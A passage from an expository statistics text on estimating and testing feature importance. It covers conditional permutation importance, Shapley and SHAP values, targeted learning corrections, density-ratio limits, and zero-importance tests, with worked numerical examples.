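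The tests on real data have a similar limitation. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use five datasets, on breast cancer, red wine, white wine, diabetes and Californian house prices. Nobody knows which real features are irrelevant, so they add an artificial one, a function of the real features plus independent noise. The conditional methods give it almost no importance at every correlation tested, with several outcome models. But this feature satisfies the additive-noise condition by construction, and a binary or skewed feature from a hospital record might not.

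### Correlated features that matter

If two features carry nearly the same information, conditional permutation importance is close to zero for both, even if both strongly affect the outcome. A better sampler does not fix this problem, which Chamma and colleagues attribute to the definition of conditional importance rather than to their procedure. They recommend removing near-duplicates before the analysis, and suggest that future work measure the importance of groups of features, such as genes in one pathway.

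In *A Principled Approach*, Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. In a model of house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area carry much of the same information. Both scores should fall if the analyst wants to know what each measurement adds beyond the other, but not if the analyst wants to know which measurements are useful for prediction.

Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman take the other side and call the shrinkage *correlation distortion*. In a linear model, the total Sobol index is the squared coefficient times the variance of $X_j$ that the other features leave unexplained. They propose dividing by that variance, which gives a *decorrelated importance*:

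$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(m(X) - m_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_j - \nu_j(X_{-j}))^2\big]}.$$

In the running example, this is $0.19/0.19 = 1$, the squared coefficient, and it stays at 1 unless the correlation is perfect.

The division restores the size of the importance but does not make the estimate more precise relative to that size. If the analyst knows the denominator, the earlier intervals for 1,000 observations, $0.19 \pm 0.057$ at a correlation of 0.9 and $0.020 \pm 0.018$ at 0.99, become $1 \pm 0.3$ and $1 \pm 0.9$. Any bias from the regressions grows by the same factor as the estimate.

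The correction is also exact only for linear functions. If $m(X) = X_1^2$ and $X_1$ has correlation $\rho$ with $X_2$, the decorrelated importance is $2 + 2\rho^2$, so it doubles as $\rho$ goes from 0 to 1. Reyero Lobo and colleagues report that Verdinelli and Wasserman considered other decorrelated measures but found that these suffered from bias and required estimation in regions with few data.

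#### Shapley values

Another response is to divide the credit between correlated features. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, averages what a feature adds to each possible set of the other features, including the empty set. Suppose the analyst scores a set of features by the variance its best predictor explains. In the running example, $X_1$ explains 3.61 alone and an additional 0.19 when $X_2$ is already included. Its Shapley value is the average of these two amounts, 1.90. The values for $X_1$ and $X_2$ sum to 3.80, the variance that both features explain together.

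But this approach also assigns importance to irrelevant features. Suppose $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$ and $X_2$ is irrelevant but has correlation 0.9 with $X_1$. Then $X_2$ alone explains 0.81 of the variance that $X_1$ explains, and it adds nothing once $X_1$ is included. Its Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, about 0.41. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that an importance measure should be zero exactly when a feature is independent of the outcome given the other features, so they reject these Shapley values for scientific discovery.

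In 2020, Williamson and Feng published a method of inference for Shapley values of this kind, with predictiveness measured by, for example, $R^2$ or classification accuracy. Twenty features form more than a million feature sets, so analysts estimate the average from a random sample of the sets.

The widely used *SHAP* scores apply the Shapley idea to individual predictions. For one case, a feature's SHAP value is the change in the prediction when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over all sets of other known features. Draws from the population fill in the unknown features, and the usual version makes these draws without conditioning on the known ones. Software typically reports the mean absolute SHAP value over all cases, and sometimes the mean square, as the feature's global importance.

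For an additive function, the SHAP value of $X_j$ is $m_j(X_j)$ minus its mean. The mean squared SHAP value is therefore $\mathrm{Var}(m_j(X_j))$, which is half of ordinary permutation importance. The table compares this quantity with the other measures.

| Measure | $X_1$ in $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, correlation 0 | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.99 | Irrelevant feature, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
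| Total Sobol index | 1 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Decorrelated importance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of explained variance | 1 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 0.41 |
| Mean squared SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, derive confidence intervals for the population mean absolute and mean squared SHAP values. Errors in the estimated SHAP values shift a simple average of their absolute values or squares in direct proportion, so the paper adds two corrections, one for these errors and one for errors in the underlying outcome regression. The estimated SHAP values must still converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and several products of estimation errors must shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$.

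The mean absolute value needs a further step because $|u|$ has a kink at zero, and a feature's effect may be zero for many people. Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|u|$ with the smooth function $|u|\tanh(\beta|u|)$ and increase $\beta$ with the sample size, quickly enough to remove the bias from smoothing but more slowly than $\sqrt n$. If the feature has no effect for anyone, the estimated variance goes to zero and the usual argument for the interval fails, so they set a minimum for the variance. This keeps the coverage valid but makes the interval wider than necessary for features of little importance.

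Correlation remains a problem for these intervals even though it does not change the SHAP scores in the table. The theorem assumes that the density of independently drawn feature values, divided by the density of the real data, has a finite moment of order slightly above two. For two normal features, this holds only if their correlation is below 0.5 in absolute value, although Whitehouse and colleagues call the assumption mild. At higher correlations, independent draws land too often where real data are extremely rare, so the theorem does not cover the running example.

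## Correcting the bias of permuted losses: one-step and targeted estimators

Conditional permutation importance computed from a single draw describes the fitted model. As an estimate of the population value, its error is proportional to the error in that model. Wang, Zhou and Hooker (2024), in *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance*, derive the influence function that removes this error and propose applying it iteratively. Their results also show why the population value of ordinary permutation importance is so hard to estimate when features are correlated.

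### A loss evaluated away from its minimum

When a conditional draw $\tilde X_j$ replaces $X_j$, the best predictor of $Y$ is $m_{-j}$ rather than $m$, because $\tilde X_j$ carries no information about $Y$ beyond what the other features provide. A small error in $\hat m$ can therefore raise or lower the redrawn loss in proportion to the error.

For a fixed function $f$ and a perfect sampler, expanding the two squares gives

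$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m - m_{-j})\,f(X)\big].$$

At $f = m$ this is $2\psi_j$, twice the total Sobol index. At a fitted model $\hat m$ it is off by exactly

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m - m_{-j})(\hat m - m)\big].$$

In the running example $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, with correlation 0.9, the importance of $X_1$ is 0.38. Suppose a learning algorithm shrinks by a tenth the part of $X_1$ that $X_2$ can't predict, and returns $0.9x_1 + 1.09x_2$. The expected loss rises only from 1 to 1.0019, but the importance falls by a tenth, to 0.342. Learning algorithms often introduce this kind of bias because, as Labayle notes in *TMLE.jl* (2025), which describes a software package for correcting it, most of them are designed for good prediction rather than unbiased estimates.

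More data can make the bias larger relative to the standard error, which shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. If the regression error shrinks as $n^{-0.3}$, the bias can shrink at the same rate, and a thousand times the data would then make it about four times as large relative to the standard error. A bias proportional to the squared regression error would instead halve relative to the standard error.

The usual interval is also too narrow. With $m$ known and many draws per row, the row-by-row loss differences in the example have a standard deviation of 0.91, so 1,000 rows give a standard error of 0.029. The efficient standard error for the population value is 0.058, twice as large. The difference comes from uncertainty about the regression and the distribution of the feature, which the usual calculation omits because it treats the model as fixed and the sampler as known.

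### Four contributions to the influence function

Write the expected loss after a conditional draw as

$$\Lambda_j = \int \big(y - m(x_j, x_{-j})\big)^2\, p(x_j \mid x_{-j})\, p(y \mid x_{-j})\, p(x_{-j})\; dx_j\, dy\, dx_{-j}.$$

The draw makes the feature and the outcome conditionally independent given $X_{-j}$, so each has a separate density given $X_{-j}$ in the integral. Moving a small share of the population to one observation $(X, Y)$ changes the function $m$ and all three densities in the integral, and each of these four changes adds a derivative to the influence function.

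The change in $m$ takes the most work. For a general loss $L$, with $L'$ its derivative in the prediction, the lemma of Wang and colleagues gives

$$\big(Y - m(X)\big)\int L'\big(y, m(X)\big)\, p(y \mid X_{-j})\, dy.$$

The residual $Y - m(X)$ measures how much the observation shifts the regression at $X$, and the integral measures how sensitive the redrawn loss is to that shift. Under squared loss, $L' = -2(y - m)$, so the integral is $2(m - m_{-j})$.

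For the other contributions, let $s^2$ be the variance of $Y$ given $X_{-j}$ and $v$ the variance of $m(X)$ given $X_{-j}$.

| What changes | Contribution under squared loss |
|---|---|
| The regression function $m$ | $2(Y - m)(m - m_{-j})$ |
| The distribution of $X_j$ given $X_{-j}$ | $(m - m_{-j})^2 - v$ |
| The distribution of $Y$ given $X_{-j}$ | $(Y - m_{-j})^2 - s^2$ |
| The distribution of $X_{-j}$ | $s^2 + v - \Lambda_j$ |

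In the sum, $s^2$ and $v$ cancel. The regression's contribution and $(m - m_{-j})^2$ combine into $(Y - m_{-j})^2 - (Y - m)^2$, which leaves

$$2(Y - m_{-j})^2 - (Y - m)^2 - \Lambda_j.$$

The loss on the original rows is simpler. The response to a change in $m$ is zero at the minimum, so its influence function is $(Y - m)^2$ minus its mean. Subtracting gives the efficient influence function of conditional permutation importance $\Psi_j$:

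$$2\big[(Y - m_{-j})^2 - (Y - m)^2\big] - \Psi_j.$$

This is twice the influence function of the total Sobol index because $\Psi_j = 2\psi_j$ in every population. Wang and colleagues omit the factor of two because they follow Hooker, Mentch and Zhou in treating conditional permutation and retraining as having the same target. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) includes a factor of one half in its definition, which makes the two targets equal under squared loss.

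### The one-step correction

The one-step correction, the average of the estimated influence function, needs three fitted components here: the regression $\hat m$, the distribution of the feature given the others, and the distribution of the outcome given the others. Under squared loss, the last two matter only through two averages. Let $\hat a$ be the average of $\hat m$ over conditional draws of the feature, and $\hat r$ the mean of the estimated outcome distribution. Both estimate $m_{-j}$. Putting the fitted components into the four contributions and simplifying gives the corrected estimate

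$$\hat\Psi_j = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[(Y_i - \hat r_i)(Y_i - \hat a_i) - (Y_i - \hat m_i)^2\Big].$$

If $\hat r$ and $\hat a$ are the same function, this is twice an ordinary loss difference. With a retrained regression for both functions, it is twice the LOCO estimate, and with averaged draws for both, it is twice Sobol-CPI with many draws. So for squared loss an analyst doesn't need the density estimates, and the correction gives estimators that were already available. With most other losses the variances don't cancel, and the analyst needs more than the two averages.

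On held-out data, the expected error of the corrected estimate is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r - m_{-j})(\hat a - m_{-j})\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat m - m)^2\big],$$

which contains only products and squares. The table shows its effect on the two familiar misfitted models, for a perfect sampler and $\hat r = m_{-1} = 1.9x_2$.

| Fitted model | Uncorrected | Correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
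| $x_1 + x_2$ (the truth) | 0.380 | 0 | 0.380 |
| $1.3x_1 + 0.7x_2$ | 0.494 | −0.150 | 0.344 |
| $0.7x_1 + 1.3x_2$ | 0.266 | +0.078 | 0.344 |

The errors of 0.114 in either direction shrink to a common error of −0.036. What remains is twice the model's fitting error.

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) that fitting error is usually the main problem for flexible learners, and that an analyst should reduce it by averaging the predictions of several models before computing importance. Averaging the models' separate importance scores reduces noise but leaves each model's fitting error in place. The two misfitted models are an unusually favorable example because their average is the true function. Scoring the averaged model gives a corrected importance of 0.380, while averaging the two corrected scores gives 0.344. Without the correction,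 either order gives 0.380 because the uncorrected score is linear in the model.

### Targeted learning

Wang and colleagues object that one-step estimates can be unstable in finite samples. A one-step estimate extrapolates along a tangent from a starting value, so a poor starting value can push it outside the range of possible values. Suppose 60 of 100 patients respond to a drug and we want to estimate the variance of the response, $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the response rate. The influence function is $(1 - 2q)(Y - q)$, where $Y$ is 1 for patients who respond and 0 for the rest, and the correction is its average over the patients. If we start from a deliberately bad value of $q = 0.1$, the plug-in estimate is 0.09 and the correction is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40$. The one-step estimate is then 0.49, although the variance of a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed 0.25. If we start from $q = 0.55$, the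 one-step estimate is 0.2425, close to the sample value of 0.24.

Targeted learning, which Mark van der Laan and Daniel Rubin introduced in 2006, changes the estimated distribution instead of the estimate. The analyst

1. starts from an estimated distribution $\hat P$ and computes the influence function $\hat\varphi$ it implies;
2. reweights the distribution to $(1 + \epsilon\hat\varphi)\hat P$, where $\epsilon$ is a single number;
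3. chooses the $\epsilon$ that makes the observed data most likely;
4. recomputes the influence function from the new distribution and repeats until the best $\epsilon$ is zero.

At $\epsilon = 0$, the slope of the log-likelihood is the sum of $\hat\varphi$ over the data. If $\epsilon = 0$ maximizes the likelihood, that sum is zero, so there is no correction left to add. In the drug example, a single reweighting moves the response rate from 0.1 to 0.6, and the estimate becomes $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Such an estimate is the target's value at an actual distribution, so it stays within the possible range. *A Fundamental Measure of Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2018) uses targeted learning in this way to estimate the average effect of a treatment and the variance of its effects between groups of patients. The final estimates are the sample mean and sample variance of the adjusted group effects,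 so the variance estimate can't be negative.

The guarantee is weaker for conditional permutation importance, because Wang and colleagues reweight the distribution but keep the fitted regression $\hat m$ fixed, and the reweighted distribution generally implies a different regression. But once the average influence function reaches zero, the estimate satisfies the same formula as the one-step estimate, with $\hat r$ and $\hat a$ taken from the reweighted distribution. The two methods then differ only in second-order terms, so they behave the same in large samples, and any advantage of one over the other must appear in small samples.

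The method requires a single coherent distribution to reweight, so it suits conditional permutation, where both losses use the same regression. Wang and colleagues leave LOCO, which trains two models separately, to future work.

#### Rates and the three-way split

Wang and colleagues require the regression $\hat m$ and both conditional densities, $\hat p(x_j \mid x_{-j})$ and $\hat p(y \mid x_{-j})$, to converge to the truth faster than $n^{-1/4}$. A density is usually harder to estimate than a mean, so for squared loss this condition is stricter than the formula above needs. Even the regression may not converge fast enough. Paillard and colleagues cite results in which the error of large neural networks typically shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ for $d$ features, which is $n^{-0.083}$ for ten features, and they report similar behaviour for random forests. They think hidden low-dimensional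 structure in the data may help, but is unlikely to bring such models up to the required rate.

The theorem requires the reweighting to converge within a bounded number of steps, a condition with no counterpart in the work of Williamson and colleagues. Wang and colleagues say that a badly chosen starting estimate could make the reweighting diverge.

Repeated reweighting also complicates cross-fitting, because the reweighting itself uses data. The theorem therefore uses a three-way split of the observations, with one part for training the models, one for reweighting the distribution and one for computing the final estimate. As in ordinary cross-fitting, the held-out part makes the Donsker condition unnecessary. Rotating the roles of the parts and averaging the resulting estimates uses all the data, and Wang and colleagues recommend four or five folds for numerical stability.

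The reweighting drives the average influence function to zero on the second part, but the theorem assumes that the average on the third part also shrinks to zero faster than $1/\sqrt n$. This assumption seems to fail in ordinary cases, because the third part had no influence on the fit, and on such data an average of terms with mean zero and positive variance shrinks at exactly $1/\sqrt n$. An analyst could fix this by choosing the last $\epsilon$ on the third part or by adding a one-step correction there.

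Implementations should also follow the lemma rather than the printed algorithm, which gives the regression's contribution the wrong sign for squared loss and evaluates it at a redrawn value of the feature. As a result, the contribution averages $2\psi_j$ instead of zero, even if every nuisance function is correct. The contribution contains the residual $Y - m(X)$, so it belongs to the distribution of the outcome given all the features. Elsewhere the paper wrongly assigns it to the distribution of $X_{-j}$, which needs no reweighting because the observed frequencies already fit it best. Omitting the contribution on that basis would leave in place the first-order error the method is meant to remove.

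### Eighty simulated datasets

Wang and colleagues compare targeted learning with the one-step correction on data from $Y = 5X_1 + \varepsilon$, where the features are normal and the noise has variance 1. The correlation between features is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Each setting has 80 datasets of 1,500 observations. They fit the regression with a generalised additive model, a random forest or a support vector machine, all at default settings, and estimate the conditional densities with a forest-based method.

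Targeted learning had higher coverage and lower bias than the one-step correction for all three learners, except for the additive model at high correlation. Wang and colleagues attribute this exception to correlated features violating the additive model's independence assumption. This is doubtful because additive models do not assume independent features, and the true regression here is additive at every correlation. The density estimate is perhaps a more likely cause. At a correlation of 0.9, the feature has a standard deviation of only 0.44 given its neighbour, and a coarse forest can easily draw values from too wide a range. An additive model that has learned the slope of 5 turns every such error into a large change in the prediction, whereas a random forest's predictions level off outside the data.

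With 80 repetitions, an estimated coverage of 95 per cent has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/80}$, or 2.4 percentage points. If the true coverage is 80 per cent, the standard error is 4.5 points. A single dataset changes the estimated coverage by 1.25 points. Eighty repetitions are therefore enough to detect intervals that fail badly, but not to distinguish 95 per cent coverage from 92.

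The setting is also easy. The feature explains 96 per cent of the outcome's variance, and its true importance is $50(1 - \rho^2)$, which is 49.5 at the lowest correlation and 9.5 at the highest. With 1,500 observations, the efficient standard error at the highest correlation is about 0.41, so the importance is about 23 standard errors from zero. Harder cases, with weak features or interactions, would better show whether the reweighting is worthwhile. It would also help to compare it with twice the cross-fitted LOCO estimate, which has the same target and needs no density estimates.

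### Shuffling without regard to the other features

The same derivation works for ordinary permutation importance at the true regression function. The replacement $X'_j$ now comes from the feature's overall distribution, and the contribution of a change in $m$ becomes

$$2\,w(X)\,(Y - m)(m - m_{-j}), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x_j)\,p(x_{-j})}{p(x_j, x_{-j})}.$$

The ratio $w$ compares how often a combination of values occurs after shuffling with how often it occurs in real data. Conditional draws leave these frequencies equal, so the ratio is 1 and drops out of the formula. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason for choosing conditional permutation.

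The ratio can be enormous. In the running example, the combination $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = -1$ is about 3,500 times as common after shuffling as before, and $X_1 = 2$, $X_2 = -2$ is about $2 \times 10^{15}$ times as common. So the shuffled loss depends heavily on values of the regression function that the data provide almost no information about.

Whether an interval is possible depends on the variance of this contribution. For two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$,

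$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(X)^2\big] = \int \frac{p(x_1)^2\,p(x_2)^2}{p(x_1, x_2)}\,dx_1\,dx_2 .$$

The logarithm of the integrand is a constant minus half of

$$\frac{(1 - 2\rho^2)(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + 2\rho\,x_1x_2}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

The integral is finite only if this expression is positive in every direction, which requires $1 - 2\rho^2 > |\rho|$, or $|\rho| < \tfrac12$. Below that limit, the integral equals $(1 - \rho^2)/\sqrt{1 - 4\rho^2}$. The same limit applied to the SHAP intervals of Whitehouse and colleagues, for the same reason.

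In the running example, $m - m_{-1}$ is $X_1 - \rho X_2$, and the full influence function has variance

$$20 + \frac{4(1 - \rho^2)^2(1 + 2\rho^2)}{(1 - 4\rho^2)^{3/2}}.$$

The next table gives the resulting standard errors for 1,000 observations. For comparison, it also gives the standard error for an analyst who knows the regression is linear and estimates the coefficient by least squares, and the efficient standard error of conditional permutation importance.

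| Correlation | Ordinary, no assumed form | Ordinary, linear form known | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 0.30 | 0.166 | 0.160 | 0.146 |
| 0.40 | 0.193 | 0.164 | 0.138 |
| 0.45 | 0.251 | 0.168 | 0.134 |
| 0.49 | 0.674 | 0.170 | 0.130 |
| 0.50 | infinite | 0.171 | 0.128 |
| 0.90 | infinite | 0.304 | 0.058 |

A regular estimator can reach $1/\sqrt n$ precision only if the target has an influence function with finite variance. So when the correlation is 0.5 or higher, no regular estimator of the population permutation importance can reach this precision without assumptions about the regression function. Better learning algorithms and targeted learning can't remove this limit.

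The linear column shows how much assuming linearity helps. At a correlation of 0.9, an analyst who is sure of linearity gets an interval of about $2 \pm 0.6$, because a linear model fitted to data along the diagonal also determines the predictions in the empty corners. The exact cut-off is specific to the normal distribution. If the features stay within fixed bounds and every combination has some minimum density, the ratio is bounded and an interval exists, though it may be very wide. None of this affects feature importance for one fixed model, because the analyst can compute that model's predictions in the corners.

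In practice this problem may go unnoticed, because the standard error is computed from the spread of the estimated influence function over the observed rows, which is always finite. Near the diagonal the ratio is small, about 0.27 at $X_1 = X_2 = 1$, and rows with huge ratios almost never turn up in a sample. Ji, van der Laan and Hubbard (2025), in *Targeted Learning Estimation of Sampling Variance for Improved Inference*, describe the same weakness in studies of treatment effects. When some kinds of patient almost never receive one of the treatments, the sample variance of the influence function tends to be too small, and tests then reject true null hypotheses too often. They propose a further correction that targets the variance itself, which could help where the variance is large but finite.

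#### What relearning changes

Wang and colleagues wrongly present the lemma with the density ratio as the influence function of "permute-and-relearn", a method that Hooker and colleagues recommend as an alternative to plain shuffling. The lemma keeps the original regression function and evaluates it on shuffled rows, which is ordinary permutation importance. Permute-and-relearn shuffles the feature and then trains a new model on the shuffled data. The shuffled feature is useless for predicting $Y$, so the best new model is $m_{-j}$ and the rise in loss is the total Sobol index, whose influence function contains no density ratio. Readers who accepted the label would rule out relearning because of a problem that relearning avoids, though it requires training one more model per feature.

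#### Other targets for correlated features

Besides the decorrelated importance of the previous section, Verdinelli and Wasserman define a *decorrelated LOCO*, the value LOCO would have if the feature were independent of the others and the regression function stayed the same. In the running example, it equals 1 at every correlation. But computing it requires evaluating the regression function in the same empty corners, and Wang and colleagues note that it has the same density ratio problem. *Feature Importance* (2023) defends the target anyway, arguing that the importance of a feature perfectly correlated with the others can't be learned from the data, and that it is better to say so than to let the correlation change the definition, as it does for LOCO and Shapley values.

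Du and colleagues avoid the corners by mapping the features to independent latent variables. They compute importance for these variables, where ordinary and conditional draws coincide, and pass it back to the original features according to how strongly each responds to each latent variable. Their intervals require the estimates of the regression, the mapping and these responses to converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$. For jointly normal features and a linear outcome, the scores reproduce a classical way of dividing up the explained variance. In the running example, each feature receives 1.90 of the total 3.80. However, if the outcome is $X_1 + \varepsilon$, the irrelevant feature $X_2$ still receives 0.41 of a total of 1, the same as its Shapley value. Du and colleagues accept this because they intend the scores to describe where predictive information appears among correlated measurements. For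 selecting features, they recommend LOCO or conditional permutation.

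## Testing whether a feature has zero importance

To select features, an analyst must test the null hypothesis of zero importance for each one. The confidence interval for the total Sobol index is valid only when the importance is positive, so the analyst can't rely on checking whether the interval excludes zero.

### The vanishing influence function

For a single observation, the influence function of the total Sobol index is the loss of the best predictor without the feature, minus the loss of the best predictor with it, minus the index. If the feature has zero importance, the two predictors are the same and the index is zero, so the influence function is zero for every observation. The sampling error that usually dominates the estimate's error then disappears, leaving only the fitting errors and the remainder, which need not be normally distributed.

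Suppose $Y = X_2 + \varepsilon$, where $X_1$ is irrelevant but has correlation 0.9 with $X_2$. An analyst fits least squares with and without $X_1$ on half of $n$ rows and compares the losses on the other half. The standard error of the difference is about $4/n$, which is 0.004 with 1,000 rows and 0.0004 with 10,000. For an important feature, ten times the data would shrink the standard error only about threefold. The estimated difference shrinks as fast as its standard error, so their ratio never becomes standard normal. In large samples the ratio behaves like $Z - |G|/2$, where $Z$ and $G$ are independent standard normal variables, and a one-sided 5 per cent test rejects the hypothesis of zero importance in only about 2.4 per cent of datasets.

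With least squares, the test is conservative here because the larger model predicts slightly worse. Flexible algorithms can instead make the test reject a true null too often. Suppose a random forest fitted with a useless feature has a mean squared error of 0.04 around the true regression, a forest fitted without it has 0.05, and their predictions typically differ by 0.1. With noise of variance 1 and 1,000 test rows, the loss difference averages 0.010 with a standard error of 0.006, so the test rejects the true null almost half the time. More test rows raise that rejection rate. Williamson and colleagues warn that the type I error rate can either be uncontrolled or go to zero, depending on how the analyst fits the regressions.

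The same problem affects features whose importance is close to zero. Bei and Navjeevan (2026), in *Inference under First-Order Degeneracy*, study quantities whose derivative is zero at some point, including the share of variance that a linear regression explains when that share is near zero. Close to such a point, an estimator's distribution depends on details that no amount of data can determine. They prove that no estimator there can be regular or median-unbiased, and that no interval can have exactly 95 per cent coverage at every nearby value, so a valid interval must have more than 95 per cent coverage at some of them. They construct intervals that remain valid near zero, but for models with a finite number of parameters.

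### Shah and Peters' impossibility theorem

A better standard error can't solve the problem completely. Gan and colleagues cite Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters's 2020 theorem about tests of conditional independence, the claim that $Y$ is independent of $X_j$ given the other features. If a test's type I error is at most 5 per cent for every continuous distribution in which the claim is true, then its power is at most 5 per cent for every continuous distribution in which the claim is false. This holds at every sample size, so such a test is no better than rejecting at random one time in twenty.

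The proof encodes one feature in the digits of another. Suppose $X_1$ helps to predict $Y$ even when $X_2$ is known. Suppose also that a second population looks the same, except that the digits of $X_2$ after the twentieth decimal place encode the value of $X_1$. In that population, $X_2$ contains all the information in $X_1$, so the null is true. No realistic dataset could distinguish the two populations, so a test that rejects the null in the first will also reject it in the second, where it is true.

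The zero-importance null under squared loss is broader than conditional independence because it concerns only the mean of $Y$. A test that is valid for the broader null is also valid for conditional independence, so the theorem applies to it too. The theorem does not apply when the other features have only a few categories, since an analyst can then shuffle $X_j$ among rows that match on all of them.

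Every useful test must therefore rule out some populations by assumption. The available tests make assumptions about either the regressions of the outcome or the distribution of the features.

### Sample splitting

Williamson and colleagues note that the difference between the two losses degenerates, but neither loss does on its own. They therefore estimate the loss with the feature and the loss without it on separate observations. The two averages are then independent, and their difference has a normal limit with positive variance even when the importance is zero. The exception is $R^2$ when no feature predicts the outcome, because both $R^2$ values are then zero and their influence functions vanish.

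Sample splitting and cross-fitting solve different problems, and an analyst can use both. According to *cv_vim*, a documentation page for the vimp package, the software divides the data into $2K$ folds. It evaluates the full model on half of the folds and the reduced model on the other half. It trains each model on every fold except the one used to evaluate it, so with $K = 5$ each model trains on 90 per cent of the data. Sample splitting is the default because inference without it is invalid when a feature has zero importance.

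The cost is a much larger standard error. In the running example $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon$, with 1,000 observations and both regressions known, the paired standard error, from losses on the same rows, is 0.029. With splitting, each loss comes from 500 rows. The full model's error has variance 1 and the reduced model's has variance 1.19, and the square of a normal error with variance $v$ has variance $2v^2$, so the standard error is

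$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{500} + \frac{2(1.19)^2}{500}} = 0.098.$$

When the data are split, the noise in the paired losses no longer cancels, and each average uses half as many rows. The importance of 0.19 is 6.6 standard errors from zero with pairing but only 1.9 with splitting, so a one-sided 5 per cent test on the split data has power of about 61 per cent. Splitting would need about 11,600 observations to match the paired precision.

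Most of the extra noise comes from randomly splitting the rows. Repeatedly re-splitting one dataset from the example gives estimates with a standard deviation of 0.094. Two analysts could easily get p-values of 0.002 and 0.16 from the same data. For a useless feature, essentially all of the noise comes from the split, and averaging over many splits would bring back the degenerate paired estimate.

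That noise also limits false rejections caused by fitting error. In the example of the two forests, the misleading difference of 0.010 is small compared with the split standard error of about 0.09, so the test rejects in about 6 per cent of samples. With enough data, the standard error would become too small to hide a persistent fitting error, so the test still needs regressions that converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$.

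### Repairs that keep the losses paired

#### A wider standard error

Verdinelli and Wasserman keep the paired estimate and add a margin. As Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe it, the test rejects when

$$\hat\psi_j > 1.645\,\mathrm{se} + \frac{c}{\sqrt n},$$

where $c$ is a constant. At zero importance the estimate shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$ if the regressions converge fast enough, so the margin eventually exceeds it and the type I error goes to zero. For any fixed positive importance, the margin becomes negligible and the power goes to one.

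The choice of $c$ matters a great deal in finite samples. Verdinelli and Wasserman reportedly set it to the standard deviation of the outcome, which in the running example gives a margin of 0.069 and power of about 99 per cent. But the standard deviation is in the units of the outcome, while importance is in those units squared. If the analyst first rescales $Y$ to have variance 1, the importance becomes 0.040, the margin becomes 0.032, and the power drops to about 37 per cent. Changing the units should not affect a test, so $c$ should be in the same squared units as the importance.

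Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a smaller margin, $c/n^\gamma$. For linear models, they allow $\gamma$ up to 1 for LOCO and up to 2 for conditional permutation importance, whose average bias shrinks faster. Their proof is incomplete because it uses Markov's inequality, which requires a non-negative quantity, and importance estimates can be negative. Also, the standard error at zero importance shrinks as $1/n$, so a margin that shrinks faster is negligible next to it, and the test depends almost entirely on the ordinary standard error.

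#### Conditional draws and rank tests

Another approach replaces $X_j$ with a draw from its distribution given the other features. If $X_j$ is irrelevant, the original value and the replacement are interchangeable, so the difference in loss is symmetric around zero, as likely to be $+a$ as $-a$. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test orders the differences by absolute size and checks whether the positive ones rank unusually high. If the draws are exact, the test's type I error is correct at any sample size, however badly the outcome model predicts.

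In practice the analyst must estimate the sampler. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the type I error is then at most

$$\alpha + d_{\mathrm{TV}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the nominal level and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the estimated and true conditional distributions. This distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any event. Their proof requires the analyst to fit the sampler on different data from the outcome model.

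The distance in the proof is calculated over all the test rows together, so it grows with the size of the test set. In the running example, suppose the sampler has the right form but its slope is off by one standard error. If the sampler is fitted to as many rows as the test uses, the distance is 0.38, and the upper bound on the rejection rate of a nominal 5 per cent test is 43 per cent. If the sampler is fitted to a hundred times as many rows, the distance is 0.04. The bound is therefore informative mainly when the analyst has many rows without recorded outcomes. It covers the worst case, and double robustness suggests that the actual error is usually much smaller.

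In *A Principled Approach*, Reyero Lobo and colleagues suggest that the same rank tests also give finite-sample guarantees for LOCO. These guarantees hold only for the two trained models. The model retrained without the feature is not interchangeable with the original, so if it happens to be less accurate, the test can reject zero importance for a feature that is useless in the population.

The *conditional predictive impact*, which David Watson and Marvin Wright published in 2021, replaces the feature with a knockoff. It compares the model's paired losses with the original feature and with the knockoff, using a t-test or an exact test. Swapping the knockoff with the original feature must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged, and the analyst must construct the knockoff without looking at the outcome. Analysts can guarantee the first condition only if they know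 the joint distribution of the features, which they rarely do. The test doesn't assume that the outcome model is good, but it has little power when the model is poor.

#### A product of residuals

The *projected covariance measure*, by Anton Lundborg, Ilmun Kim, Shah and Richard Samworth (2024), uses a statistic that does not degenerate. The analyst uses one half of the data to look for a function $h(X)$ that captures what $X_j$ seems to add to the prediction of $Y$. On the other half, the analyst regresses both $Y$ and $h(X)$ on the other features, multiplies the two residuals in each row and averages the products. If $X_j$ adds nothing to the mean of $Y$, the products average to zero whatever $h$ is. Their variance stays positive relative to the size of $h$, so the average divided by its standard error is approximately normal in large samples.

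The test assumes that the product of the two regressions' errors shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, once $h$ is on a fixed scale, so one regression can converge slowly if the other converges fast enough. The residuals must also have enough finite moments, but the test doesn't require the full distribution of $X_j$ given the other features.

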